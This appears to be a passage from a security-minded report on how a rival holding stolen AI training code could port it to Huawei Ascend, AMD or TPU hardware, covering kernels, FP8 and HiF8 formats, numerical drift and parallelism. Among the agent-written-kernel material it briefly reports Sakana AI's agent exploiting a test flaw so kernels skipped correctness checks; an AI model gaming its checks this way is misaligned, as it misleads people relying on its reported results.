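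DeepSeek's libraries are therefore efficient enough for a commercial service, but the figures cover only inference. They include no backward pass and don't show whether small errors build up over months of training. The release is also incomplete and tied to particular software. 聯合新聞網 reports in *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1* that the release requires CANN 9.3, a newer version than DeepGEMM-Ascend needed in September, and that operators must add their own cache system and load balancing.

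In other projects, where the kernels behind an interface are less mature, models can lose speed, stability or precision. SGLang, an open-source inference engine, publishes settings for running V4-Flash on Ascend that turn off several optimised DeepGEMM and TileLang routines and send one type of matrix multiplication to plain PyTorch. The model runs, but without some of the code that makes it fast on Nvidia chips. The *Release notes* for the Ascend version of vLLM, another inference engine, list one model whose memory use can grow until the service fails and another that loses 15 percent of its throughput. They also describe a fault in which the software rearranges stored attention data before all of it has arrived, which can make results imprecise. An interface fixes a function's inputs and outputs but usually not when the data must be ready or how the result is rounded, so a replacement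 can match every call and still differ in timing and rounding.

Switching communication libraries carries the same risk in training. Ported code has to use Huawei's HCCL instead of Nvidia's NCCL, and 雷峰网 warns that a mistake in adapting a single collective operation could ruin a whole run without any visible error.

DeepSeek had an advantage because it owned the code on both sides of the interface. A rival that steals another laboratory's code will find calls to private libraries that have no published Ascend version. The rival could at least learn what each function should do from the stolen source, and what each should return from any tests stolen with it.

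### A port that ran but was wrong

Huang's port of DeepSeek-V4-Flash to AMD's MI250 shows that a port can run fast without working correctly. The example concerns inference rather than training, and it rests on the account of one engineer at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's Guangzhou campus. The existing AMD software was written for two newer chip architectures, and the model stores most of its expert weights in FP4, a 4-bit format for which the MI250 has no matrix hardware. An early version generated about 60 tokens per second, but Huang later found that its results were invalid.

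Each expert in the model performs two rounds of matrix multiplication. On the MI250, the original kernel for the first round returned zeros. Huang replaced it and compared the results of both rounds with a direct calculation, using cosine similarity. This measure is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The first round scored 0.999996, but the second scored about 0.24.

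Huang traced which output columns matched and found that the kernel put blocks of 16 rows in the wrong order. Within each group of 128 rows, the eight blocks came out as 0, 2, 4, 6, 1, 3, 5, 7, with only the first and last in the right place. If the blocks are about equal in magnitude and otherwise unrelated, two correct blocks out of eight would give a similarity of about 0.25, close to what Huang measured. The fix rearranges the weights once, during loading, in the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, 7. This cancels the kernel's reordering and adds no time to generation.

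Huang then checked the model against a fixed prompt about the capital of France, for which the exact output tokens were known. The corrected version produced them, but at only 14.2 to 15.0 tokens per second. Further tuning brought the speed back to 60.20 tokens per second, with the largest gain coming from replacing AMD's standard library with a faster method of adding up results across the chips. The uncorrected version had run at almost the same speed while computing the model incorrectly. A benchmark that counts only tokens per second would not detect this error, because a matrix multiplication takes about as long with misplaced weights as with correct ones.

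Comparison with a reference also missed some errors. One kernel read the scale factors for the model's expert weights in the wrong order, which tests that gave every factor the same value could not reveal. In another case, most of the chips read attention settings that belonged to the first chip. The old kernel had the same mistake, so a new kernel that matched it exactly would also have been wrong. In September, the first output token still differed between repeated runs for two of sixteen long requests.

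Readable output is even weaker evidence. *ds4-ascend*, a port of the same model to Huawei's Ascend 310P3, gives readable answers in short, repeatable tests. Its developer explicitly does not claim that it works for long texts, several prompts or batches of requests.

The reordering fault could be harder to find in training. A new model starts with random weights, so it could learn equally well with its rows in a different order, as long as the forward and backward passes used the same order. If only one pass reordered the rows, the gradients would be wrong, but training might continue and the loss might still fall. A rival without the laboratory's records would need to check both passes against a slow, plain version of the model on varied inputs.

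### Kernels written by AI agents

An AI agent can start from the stolen kernel or from a plain PyTorch version of the same operation. It writes a kernel for the new chip, compiles it, compares its output with the plain version, measures its speed and tries again. KernelBench, a 2025 benchmark from Stanford, introduced the usual measure, fast_p, which is the share of tasks on which the new kernel is both correct and more than *p* times as fast as PyTorch. A kernel can therefore pass at *p* = 1 and still be much slower than one an expert has tuned by hand.

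MultiKernelBench, also from 2025, extended such tests to Huawei's Ascend chips and Google's TPUs. The language models did worse on platforms for which they had probably seen less code in training. Coding agents have improved much since then, so the result is better evidence of which chips are hard to write kernels for than of what agents can do now. The agents in *AVO* worked on attention kernels for Nvidia's chips, which have the most public code and profiling tools.

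When an agent ports kernels, the tests that check its work matter as much as the agent. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its agent had produced some CUDA kernels that ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch operations. It later acknowledged that the agent had exploited a flaw in the test program that let some kernels skip the correctness check. An agent could also have passed the constant-scale tests in Huang's port with an incorrect kernel, though less deliberately.

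vLLM's Ascend project uses an agent for a related task, adapting its code whenever the main vLLM software changes. The workflow divides the changes into small steps and requires automated tests after each one. If the agent cannot repair a failure within a set number of attempts, it saves its work and a description of the problem, then stops. A rival could organise a port in the same way. Stolen tests would help it more than stolen CUDA kernels, since an agent can write many new kernels but cannot know which are correct without something to check them against.

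### Which methods give working, correct and efficient code

| Method | Runs | Correct | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Often, for ordinary CUDA code on AMD GPUs | Not assured; warp size is a common danger | Rarely, for the kernels that matter most |
| Portable language | Where the compiler supports the chip | Likely for simple kernels, but each needs checking | After retuning, if the language exposes enough of the chip |
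| Same-interface library | At once, on the supported chip and software version | Depends on the library's tests | Yes, if experts have tuned it for that chip |
| AI agents | Often, after repeated attempts | Only as far as the tests can show | Possible, but less proven outside Nvidia's chips |

A rival with Ascend 950 chips would probably do best to use DeepSeek's public libraries wherever the stolen code makes similar calls, and to have engineers or agents write the remaining kernels in TileLang. A rival with AMD chips could translate the ordinary code first and then replace the slow kernels. With any of these methods, getting a correct port also requires a trusted reference version and tests broad enough to expose errors like those on the MI250. A rival that obtained only the fast kernels would have to build both.

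## Number formats and whether a training recipe still works on other chips

Even a bug-free port can compute slightly different numbers from the original code, because chips store numbers in different formats, round them by different rules and add them in a different order. Whether a stolen recipe still produces a good model depends on how much of this the training can tolerate.

### How chips store numbers

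Floating-point formats work like scientific notation in binary. One bit holds the sign, several hold the exponent (the power of two that sets the number's size), and the rest hold the mantissa (the number's leading digits). Extra exponent bits widen the range, and extra mantissa bits narrow the gaps between neighbouring values.

| Format | Exponent / mantissa bits | Largest value | Smallest positive value | Step just above 1 | 0.35 becomes |
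|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 / 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 0.0000001 | 0.35000 |
| BF16 | 8 / 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.008 | 0.34961 |
| FP16 | 5 / 10 | 65,504 | 0.00000006 | 0.001 | 0.35010 |
| FP8, E5M2 | 5 / 2 | 57,344 | 0.000015 | 0.25 | 0.37500 |
| FP8, E4M3 | 4 / 3 | 448 | 0.002 | 0.125 | 0.34375 |
| HiF8 (Huawei) | varies | 32,768 | 0.0000002 | 0.125 | 0.34375 |

To store 0.35, a chip writes it as 1.4 × 2⁻² and rounds 1.4 to the nearest value the number format can represent. In E4M3, the values on either side of 1.4 are 1.375 and 1.5, so the chip rounds to 1.375 and the result is 1.8 percent too small. In E5M2, they are 1.25 and 1.5, so it rounds to 1.5 and the result is 7 percent too large.

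*Ascend HiFloat8 Format for Deep Learning* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains why FP8 has two variants. IBM tried E5M2 for everything in 2018 and lost a great deal of accuracy on Transformers, the type of network behind language models. A year later it switched to E4M3 for weights and activations and kept E5M2 for gradients, which vary more in size. Nvidia built this combination into the H100 in 2022.

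A 4-bit floating-point number can have only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. These are useful only if a group of numbers shares a scale factor. In MXFP4, an industry standard, 32 numbers share a factor that must be a power of two. In Nvidia's NVFP4, 16 numbers share a factor stored in FP8, so the factor fits the group more closely. MXFP8 applies the MXFP4 method to 8-bit numbers.

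Luo and colleagues at Huawei designed HiF8 so that one 8-bit format could serve all of training. A short extra field records how many bits the exponent uses. Values from 0.125 up to 16 have three mantissa bits, those further from 1 have two or one, and the smallest have none. *Unleashing Low-Bit Inference on Ascend NPUs* (2026) describes how software converts a number by finding its exponent and deriving the number of mantissa bits from it. E4M3 rounds 300 to 288 and 0.0005 to 0, while HiF8 rounds them to 256 and about 0.00049.

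### Formats that each chip supports

A chip supports a format natively if its matrix units can multiply numbers stored in it.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit floating point | 4-bit floating point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | BF16, FP16 | – | – |
| Nvidia H100, H800 | BF16, FP16 | FP8 | – |
| Nvidia B200, GB300 | BF16, FP16 | FP8, MXFP8 | MXFP4, NVFP4 |
| AMD MI250 | BF16, FP16 | – | – |
| AMD MI300X | BF16, FP16 | FP8 (AMD's own variant) | – |
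| AMD MI355X | BF16, FP16 | FP8, MXFP8 | MXFP4 |
| Google TPU v5p, v6e | BF16 | – | – |
| Google TPU7x (Ironwood) | BF16 | FP8 | – |
| Amazon Trainium2 | BF16, FP16 | FP8 | – |
| Amazon Trainium3 | BF16, FP16 | FP8, MXFP8 | MXFP4 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | BF16, FP16 | – | – |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | BF16, FP16 | FP8, MXFP8, HiF8 | MXFP4 |

Number formats with the same name can differ between chips. On AMD's MI300X, nearly every FP8 bit pattern represents half the value it does on an Nvidia chip. Code that copies FP8 weights from an Nvidia chip to an MI300X without doubling their scale factors will run but give wrong results.

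The Ascend 910C supports 8-bit integers but not 8-bit floating point (FP8). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* gives its peak speed as 800 trillion operations per second in FP16. Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote speech for Huawei, gave the 950's speed as 1,000 trillion in FP8 or HiF8 and 2,000 trillion in MXFP4. Moving FP8 code from 16-bit arithmetic on the 910C to native FP8 on the 950 would therefore raise a rival's peak speed by only 25%, though it would also reduce memory use and data traffic.

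Most Ascend owners will have the older chips for some time. According to Xu, Huawei had deployed more than 300 systems with up to 384 910Cs each by September 2025. Tom's Hardware reported in September 2026 that Huawei cannot yet make enough chips for the domestic market, and that it expects many Chinese developers to begin training on the 950DT, the version meant for training, in 2027. Renting the newer chips may be quicker than buying them. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) gives launch dates of 30 September in China and 30 November in other markets.

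Training in 4-bit formats would widen the gap again. Tom's Hardware lists Nvidia's next chip, the VR200, at 35,000 trillion operations per second for training in NVFP4. Huawei's Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027, should reach 4,000 trillion in FP4.

### DeepSeek-V3's FP8 recipe

DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia H800s, which have the same Hopper tensor cores as the H100. The code runs all three matrix multiplications of each linear layer in FP8. It keeps the embedding, the output layer, the expert router, normalisation and attention in BF16 or FP32, because errors there do more harm.

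Before each multiplication, the code divides the numbers into small groups, which are tiles of 128 neighbouring values from one token for activations and 128-by-128 blocks for weights. It finds the largest absolute value in each group, multiplies the whole group by the scale factor that turns that value into 448, the maximum of E4M3, and rounds the results.

Suppose one activation in a large matrix is 100 and another, in a different tile, is 0.0002. If the whole matrix shares one scaling factor, 4.48, the small value becomes 0.0009, which E4M3 rounds to zero. If each tile has its own factor and the largest value in the small value's tile is 0.01, that tile's factor is 44,800. The small value then becomes 8.96, which the chip stores as 9, an error of less than half a percent. Because each small group of values has its own factor, DeepSeek was able to use E4M3 for gradients too, instead of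 the wider-range E5M2.

Hopper's tensor cores lose precision when they add up the products, which is the weakness that DeepGEMM works around. They keep only about 14 bits of a running FP8 sum, far fewer than FP32 does. With 13 bits after the leading one, a sum above 4,096 can change only in steps of 0.5, so the tensor cores drop any smaller product. In a test with random matrices and 4,096 products per sum, the largest error was nearly 2 percent. DeepSeek's kernel therefore moves the partial sum out of the tensor cores after every 128 products, multiplies it by the scale factors and adds it to a total in FP32. While one group of warps does this, another keeps the tensor cores busy.

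DeepSeek compared the recipe with BF16 training on two models, one of about 16 billion parameters trained on 1.33 trillion tokens and one of about 230 billion parameters trained on 0.9 trillion. In both cases, the loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the BF16 run's loss.

A rival needs to know which parts of this recipe are specific to the model and which to Hopper. The pause after 128 products compensates for a weakness in Hopper. The value 448, to which the recipe scales the largest number in each tile, is specific to E4M3, and a rival that switched to HiF8 without changing it would get poor results. HiF8 has one mantissa bit at that size, so its nearest values are 384 and 512. Because 448 is halfway between them and Huawei's rule rounds such numbers up, the largest value in every tile would come out 14 percent too high.

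### Training without FP8

BF16 is the obvious replacement on a chip without FP8. The engineers delete the scale factors and the regular transfers to FP32, which simplifies the code. The switch also avoids the usual danger of a format change, because BF16 is more precise than FP8 and has a far wider range.

A rival that trains in BF16 instead of FP8 needs more memory, moves more data and takes longer. V3 stores many activations in FP8 between the forward and backward passes, and these take twice the space in BF16. A rival without spare memory must recompute more of them or spread the model over more chips. The optimiser's data take no extra space, because DeepSeek already kept them in BF16 and FP32.

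V3 sends each activation to an expert as one byte and gets the result back as two. Using BF16 in both directions would take two bytes each way, raising expert traffic by a third. The matrix arithmetic would take twice as long on a Hopper chip, which leaves more time to send that traffic while the chip is computing. If FP8 multiplications filled half of each training step, switching them to BF16 would make the step one and a half times as long and raise V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours to about 4.2 million.

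A BF16 chip can also imitate FP8. Every E4M3 value has an exact BF16 equivalent, so software can round a number to the nearest FP8 value and then store and multiply it as BF16. This saves no time, but it lets a rival reproduce the original rounding and compare its results with stolen test data. The same method works for 4-bit weights, such as those of V4's experts. *DeepSeek-V4* notes that current hardware multiplies FP4 by FP8 no faster than FP8 by FP8, so a rival without FP4 would need more memory but wouldn't lose speed.

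Chips that offer FP16 but not BF16, such as Nvidia's V100, cause more trouble. Small gradients become zero in FP16, so the code has to multiply the loss by a large factor before the backward pass and divide the gradients by it afterwards. A codebase written for BF16 may not contain this step.

### Why two correct chips give different results

The result of floating-point addition can depend on the order of the terms. In BF16, the next value above 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258. Chips with different tile sizes add the same products in a different order, so their sums can differ even when both compute correctly.

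Rounding rules also vary. Most chips round a number halfway between two representable values to the one whose last bit is zero, while HiF8 rounds it away from zero. The number 1.0625 therefore becomes 1 in E4M3 under the first rule and 1.125 in HiF8 under the second. Luo and colleagues calculate that such ties occur about once in a million conversions from FP32. Converting directly from BF16 cuts the mantissa from seven bits to three, so about one number in 16 is a tie, and the two rules disagree on half of those.

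Chips and libraries also differ in how they approximate functions such as exponentials and square roots. FlashAttention-4, for example, uses a polynomial for exponentials. Approximations can also fail outright, as Anthropic learned in 2025 when a fast method of finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned wrong ones on TPUs.

### From small differences to failed runs

In a dense network, differences of this size mostly behave like a little noise. A mixture of experts is more sensitive because its router sends each token only to the experts with the highest scores. If two experts score 0.1250 and 0.1249 for a token, a difference in the fourth decimal place can send the token to a different expert, which changes everything later computed from that token.

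While training V4, DeepSeek's engineers ran into loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss. Returning to an earlier checkpoint helped only temporarily. They traced the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, and the routing seemed to make these values worse. They used two remedies. The first limits certain values in those layers to between −10 and 10. The second uses a slightly older copy of the parameters to choose experts. This second remedy makes each step take about 20 percent longer, so the software turns it on only after a spike. DeepSeek does not blame rounding for the spikes, but different rounding could change when such a run becomes unstable. A rival that sees a spike on new hardware therefore has to find out whether the model or a faulty kernel caused it. Stolen code would at least include the limits and the spike detector.

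In reinforcement learning, a model improves by generating answers and receiving scores for them. One program usually generates the answers, and another recomputes each token's probability to update the weights. The method assumes that both programs represent the same model, which makes it particularly vulnerable to numerical differences between them. For example, their log-probabilities might differ by 0.001 per token over an answer of 10,000 tokens. If the differences are random, they mostly cancel and add up to about 0.1, which changes the probability of the whole answer by about 10 percent. If they all have the same sign, they add up to 10, and the probability is wrong by a factor of about 22,000. A rival that generates answers on one kind of chip and trains on another is more exposed to these errors than the laboratory was.

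### Comparing training runs across chips

Engineers cannot expect identical numbers from two kinds of chip, so they need to know how much difference is normal. They can start both runs from the same checkpoint, with the same data in the same order, and compare the first loss before any update. They then compare the size of the gradients layer by layer, and finally the loss over thousands of steps. Two runs on the original chip with different random seeds show how far apart healthy runs drift. DeepSeek judged its 0.25 percent difference in loss in this way, and considered it within the ordinary randomness of training. At a loss of 2, the difference is 0.005. The loss varies from step to step, so DeepSeek smoothed both curves before comparing them.

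Some tests do allow exact comparison between chips. If an engineer fills two BF16 matrices with whole numbers between −3 and 3 and each sum has 4,096 products, every total lies between −36,864 and 36,864. FP32 holds every whole number in that range exactly, so two correct chips must return identical results whatever the order of addition. With varied inputs, this test would expose misplaced rows like those in the MI250 port, but not differences in rounding.

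Laboratories rarely publish the same long training run on two vendors' chips. DeepSeek reports that overlapping expert computation with communication makes general inference 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong versions without the overlap across Nvidia and Ascend chips, but these figures measure speed, not whether the chips' results agree. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's further training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the 910C comes closer to testing the recipe, since that chip lacks both low-precision formats the model uses, but it started from a finished model and did not repeat the original training. Ant Group has trained models on chips from several vendors, which also suggests that the differences are manageable.

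### Kernels that repeat every bit

Ordinary GPU code can give different results from one run to the next, even on the same chip. During the backward pass, many processing units (SMs) add to the same number in memory in whatever order they finish, and that order can change the result. *DeepSeek-V4* describes kernels that remove this variation. In the backward pass of attention, each SM adds into its own buffer, and a final step sums the buffers in a fixed order. For the experts, the code fixes the token order in advance and gives each sending chip a separate buffer.

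The kernels are also batch-invariant, so a token gets exactly the same result, to the last bit, regardless of its position in the batch. Attention kernels often split one long text among several SMs to balance the load, which changes the order of addition. DeepSeek wrote one kernel that uses a single SM per text and another that uses several, and made both add in the same order. For matrix multiplication, it dropped most uses of a common technique that splits long sums among processors, and tuned its library to recover the lost speed. Training and text generation then match bit for bit, which removes a mismatch that can harm reinforcement learning.

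These properties make a port easier to check. If a run repeats exactly, engineers can change one kernel, run the same step again and find the first operation whose output changed. Otherwise, they would have to tell real errors from random variation. DeepSeek uses exact comparison when it replaces a hand-written CUDA kernel with one in TileLang. It made the TileLang compiler simplify formulas as Nvidia's compiler does, turned off fast approximations by default and let programmers set the order of addition.

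Exact comparison works best between kernels for the same chip. Another vendor's matrix unit may sum the products of a multiplication in a different order, and software cannot change that. But if both kernels are repeatable, the difference between their results on a given input is fixed, so engineers can trace it through the layers. A rival could also run the same step on two of its own machines and treat any disagreement as a sign of faulty hardware. To do any of this on an Ascend chip, the rival would have to find or write repeatable kernels for it.

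### When a recipe transfers

The evidence suggests that a training recipe will still work on a new chip that computes at least as precisely as the old one. Learning rates, data mixtures and layer sizes aren't specific to any chip, and DeepSeek's tests found almost no difference in loss between FP8 and BF16. A rival that replaces FP8 with BF16 can expect slower training, but the resulting model will probably be no worse.

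The known failures came from small choices in low-precision arithmetic. When DeepSeek kept the FP8 format but scaled activation gradients in blocks of 128 by 128 instead of tiles, a model of about 16 billion parameters diverged during training on some 300 billion tokens. Luo and colleagues simulated training in HiF8 and found that nearly all their networks did well with one simple rounding rule. But for YOLO-V3-Tiny, a small image-recognition network, parts of the loss curve collapsed and the final accuracy was 1.67 percent below that of FP32. Partly random rounding in the backward pass brought the results close to normal. These were Huawei's own simulations, so they are weaker evidence about large language models on real chips.

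A rival that wants the speed of a different 8-bit or 4-bit format therefore has to repeat experiments that the laboratory has already run. DeepSeek's comparisons indicate how much compute this might take. The four runs took roughly 2.6 × 10²³ FLOPs if the smaller model used about 2.4 billion parameters per token and the larger about 21 billion, as the similar DeepSeek-V2-Lite and V2 do. That is about 8 percent of the compute used to pretrain V3, not counting any failed attempts.

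## Chip-to-chip networks, DeepSeek's H800 code and the re-planning of parallelism

A rival that has replaced the kernels and chosen a number format still has to get thousands of chips to train one model together. Its network will probably differ from the laboratory's, so the rival has to work out which parts of the stolen parallelism plan still make sense.

### The traffic each form of parallelism creates

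DeepSeek-V3's dimensions show how much the four forms of parallelism differ. Between layers, the model represents each token as 7,168 numbers, which take about 14 kilobytes (KB) in BF16. It has 61 layers, 58 of which contain experts.

| Form | What the chips exchange | How often | Traffic per token, forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients | Once per step | None |
| Pipeline, 16 stages | The output of each stage | At 15 boundaries | 14 KB per boundary, 0.2 MB in all |
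| Expert | Tokens and the experts' results | Out and back in each expert layer | 172 KB per layer, 10 MB in all |
| Tensor, groups of 8 | Partial sums | Twice per layer | 400 KB per layer, 24 MB in all |

The last row is hypothetical, because V3 did not use tensor parallelism in training. It assumes that the eight chips add up their partial sums by passing them around a ring.

Data parallelism tolerates slow links because its traffic can overlap with the backward pass. Tensor parallelism tolerates them less well because a layer usually cannot continue until the sum of the chips' partial results has arrived.

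Expert traffic is also irregular, because the text determines which experts each token needs. The cloud company Nebius, which worked with PyTorch on a recipe for training DeepSeek-V3, says this traffic quickly dominates the running time and that NCCL's standard collectives handle it poorly.

### Three network designs

Nvidia clusters use fast links within groups of GPUs and slower links between the groups. In DeepSeek's cluster, NVLink connected the eight GPUs in each node, and InfiniBand connected the nodes. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) lists the H800's NVLink bandwidth as 200 gigabytes per second (GB/s) in each direction, or about 160 in practice. Each GPU's InfiniBand card provided 50 GB/s, or about 40 in practice. A parallelism plan for this network has to keep as much traffic as possible inside each node. Nvidia's newer racks expand the fast-linked group to 72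 GPUs and raise the speed to 900 GB/s in each direction.

Google connects each TPU directly to its neighbours in a torus, a grid whose opposite edges are joined. Larger TPUs such as the v5p use a three-dimensional torus, so each chip has six neighbours. This works well for collectives that pass data around a ring, because every chip can use all its links at once. It works less well for expert traffic, in which data may have to cross many links. If every chip in a 16 × 16 × 16 torus sends data to every other, each byte crosses 12 links on average, four in each dimension. Each chip has six outgoing links, so it gets only half a link's bandwidth for its own data. In a 4 × 4 × 4 torus, each byte crosses three links on average, and each chip gets two links' bandwidth. Engineers planning parallelism on TPUs therefore have to consider the shape of a group of chips as well as its size.

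Huawei's CloudMatrix384 connects 384 Ascend chips through one fast network, the Unified Bus. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of 48 nodes in 12 racks, with four more racks for switches. The switches have enough capacity for every node to send at full speed. According to Huawei's engineers, bandwidth between nodes is less than 3 percent lower than within a node, and the added delay is less than a microsecond. Tensor and expert parallelism can therefore extend across nodes. A separate, slower network (the RDMA plane) connects one 384-chip system to another, and a third handles storage and management.

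### How DeepSeek fitted V3 to the H800

To comply with US export rules, Nvidia built the H800 with the same tensor cores as the H100 but cut the NVLink bandwidth from 900 to 400 GB/s, counting both directions. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of these chips and designed much of the communication between them around the slower link.

The team avoided tensor parallelism, which Zhao and colleagues say was inefficient at this bandwidth. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes 16 pipeline stages and divides the experts in a layer among groups of 64 GPUs, with each group spread over eight nodes. A layer has 256 routed experts, so each GPU holds four and each node holds 32. To fit the model into memory without tensor parallelism, the code recomputes some operations that take little compute in the backward pass and splits the optimiser's data among the copies of the model.

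The engineers then changed the model's router to send each token to at most four nodes. V3 uses eight experts per token, which could otherwise sit on eight different nodes. The router ranks the nodes by the scores of their best experts for that token, keeps the top four, and chooses the eight experts from those. A token crosses InfiniBand only once for each node, even if several of its experts are there. It arrives at the GPU in the same position as the one that sent it, and that GPU forwards it over NVLink to the right experts. DeepSeek calculated that, because NVLink is 3.2 times as fast as InfiniBand, a token could use up to 13 experts on four nodes with the same communication overhead.

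Even with the limit, communication between nodes took about as long as computation. If the two had alternated, the GPUs would have been idle about half the time. DeepSeek designed a pipeline schedule called DualPipe to run them at the same time. It divides each layer's work into computing attention, sending tokens to experts, running the experts and collecting their results. It pairs the forward pass of one small batch with the backward pass of another, so one batch computes while the other communicates. Batches enter the pipeline from both ends, and the GPUs have to store two copies of the parameters.

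DualPipe also reduces idle time at the start and end of a step. Suppose a stage's forward pass takes 1 unit of time and its backward pass takes 2, half of it spent on weight gradients. With 16 stages, DeepSeek's formulas give 45 idle units for the conventional schedule, 15 for an earlier improved schedule called ZB1P, and 14 for DualPipe if an overlapped forward and backward pass take 3 units together. DualPipe's main advantage over ZB1P is therefore that it hides communication. In V3's training, idle pipeline time took 2.06 seconds of a 19.93-second step.

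DeepSeek reserved 20 of the H800's 132 SMs, or 15 percent, for communication, which left their tensor cores idle. Some warps on these SMs send data over InfiniBand, some forward it to NVLink and some receive it, and the code shifts warps between these tasks as the load changes. Custom PTX instructions and a tuned message size reduce the communication's use of the L2 cache, so it interferes less with the kernels doing arithmetic.

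DeepSeek published its expert-communication library, DeepEP, in February 2025. The original version used one PTX load instruction in a way that Nvidia's specification leaves undefined. DeepSeek had found that this use worked on Hopper, and included a switch to turn it off on other chips.

### Which parts of V3's communication code carry over

| Technique | Where it is useful | Reason |
|---|---|---|
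| Avoiding tensor parallelism | H800 | Responds to the reduced NVLink speed |
| 20 SMs and the tuned message size | H800 | Match its links and number of processors |
| A limit of exactly four nodes | H800 | Suits its 4:1 ratio of link speeds |
| The undefined PTX load | Hopper chips, including the H800 | DeepSeek confirmed it only there |
| InfiniBand first, then NVLink | Nvidia clusters | Any such cluster of several nodes has both kinds of link |
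| Separate warps for each communication task | Nvidia clusters | Relies on how Nvidia's SMs run threads |
| Transfers that the GPU starts itself | Nvidia clusters | Needs a GPU and a network card designed to work together |
| Pairing forward and backward work | General | Any chip that can compute and communicate at once benefits |
| Sending one copy of a token to each island | General | Saves traffic wherever some links are slower |
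| Sending tokens in 8 bits | General | Cuts traffic, if the chip has a suitable format |

In the least portable of the Nvidia techniques, the GPU starts transfers itself. In older designs, the GPU notifies a CPU thread, which instructs the network card. DeepEP lets the GPU write its request to the card directly, which saves time when there are many small messages. *UCCL-EP* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes DeepEP's poor portability to this direct control of the card. The paper's alternative sends requests through the CPU again, so that engineers do not need separate code for every combination of GPU and network card.

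Some of the original code is already out of date on Nvidia's own chips. In *SwiftEP*, Li, Liu and colleagues criticise libraries such as DeepEP for using too many SMs during inference. DeepSeek has since rewritten DeepEP to use several times fewer, with an NCCL feature that lets GPUs start transfers themselves. The basic design has lasted longer. *Anatomy of a high-performance EP kernel* credits DeepEP with setting the modern form of expert-parallel kernels, and explains that form with an example of eight GPUs in two nodes. A competent engineer could learn the design from public sources.

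For its next major model, DeepSeek removed the limit on how many nodes each token could be sent to and redesigned the parallelism to keep training efficient, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. It kept an adjusted form of DualPipe. A new kernel divides the experts into small groups called waves. While the chip computes one wave, it fetches the tokens for the next and sends back the results of the previous one.

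Other changes in V4's plan follow from the model rather than the chips. Its optimiser, Muon, needs the whole gradient of each matrix, so the code can no longer cut matrices at arbitrary points when it divides the optimiser's work. V4's attention also compresses groups of neighbouring tokens, and a group may straddle two chips when the code splits a long text among several. Each chip therefore sends its last few entries to the next one before compression. A rival could reuse this logic on almost any hardware if the collectives it relies on work there.

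### When communication can hide behind computation

*DeepSeek-V4* gives a condition for hiding expert traffic completely:

C / B ≤ V_comp / V_comm

C is the chip's peak arithmetic speed and B is its bandwidth to other chips. V_comp is the amount of computation and V_comm is the amount of data sent. If the condition holds, data arrive at least as fast as the chip can process them, and adding bandwidth brings no gain.

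Each expert in V4-Pro has three matrices of 7,168 by 3,072. Processing one token takes two operations per matrix entry, or about 132 million FLOPs. Sending the token to the expert takes 7,168 bytes and returning the result takes twice that, for a total of 21,504 bytes. That is 6,144 FLOPs per byte, so each GB/s of bandwidth is enough to hide communication behind computation running at about 6.1 trillion FLOPs per second.

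The Ascend 910C does not support FP8. If it sends tokens in BF16 in both directions, each token takes 28,672 bytes and the limit falls to 4,608.

| Chip and link | Peak speed (trillion FLOPs/s) | Bandwidth, one way (GB/s) | C / B | Limit for V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800, InfiniBand | 1,976 (FP8) | 50 | 39,520 | 6,144 |
| H800, NVLink | 1,976 (FP8) | 200 | 9,880 | 6,144 |
| Nvidia 72-GPU rack, NVLink | 4,500 (FP8) | 900 | 5,000 | 6,144 |
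| Ascend 910C, Unified Bus | 800 (BF16) | 392 | 2,041 | 4,608 |
| Ascend 910C, between systems | 800 (BF16) | 50 | 16,000 | 4,608 |

The H800's peak speed is derived from the utilisation Zhao and colleagues report, then doubled for FP8. The two Ascend bandwidths are the commonly quoted figures. The 910C would still meet the condition inside a CloudMatrix384 at half the quoted bandwidth. Its relatively slow arithmetic helps because it leaves more time for communication between chips.

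At peak speed, the H800 misses the condition over InfiniBand by a factor of more than six, but no chip trains at its peak. V3's training ran at 432 trillion FLOPs per second per GPU, or 8,640 FLOPs for each byte that InfiniBand could carry. V3's experts are smaller than V4-Pro's and do only 4,096 FLOPs of computation per byte transferred, but the four-node limit can halve the traffic, raising this to 8,192. That is close to 8,640, which fits DeepSeek's estimate that communication and computation took about the same time. By the same rough calculation, V4-Pro without a node limit would fall short on an H800 cluster, so a rival running V4's code on H800s might have to restore the limit that DeepSeek had removed.

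The condition doesn't account for the time each message takes to start, or for some experts receiving more tokens than others. DeepSeek adds that a kernel that keeps arithmetic, memory and network busy at once may draw so much power that the chip slows itself down.

### Re-planning V3 for five CloudMatrix384 systems

Suppose a rival has stolen V3's training code and owns five CloudMatrix384 systems, with 1,920 Ascend 910C chips in total. Each chip has two dies, each with 64 gigabytes of memory. The software treats every die as a separate device, so the rival has 768 devices per system and 3,840 in all.

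The engineers first have to decide which traffic will cross the slow links between systems. Gradients are the obvious choice, so each system should hold a complete copy of the model. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, about 654 billion of them in routed experts. The engineers can spread each expert's parameters over the whole system, but every die in a pipeline stage needs its own copy of that stage's remaining parameters.

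The 768 dies allow several combinations of pipeline and expert parallelism. V3's recipe fixes the full batch at 15,360 texts, and the combination chosen determines how many each die gets.

| Pipeline stages × dies sharing the experts | Memory per die before activations | Texts per die in each step | Idle time with a simple pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
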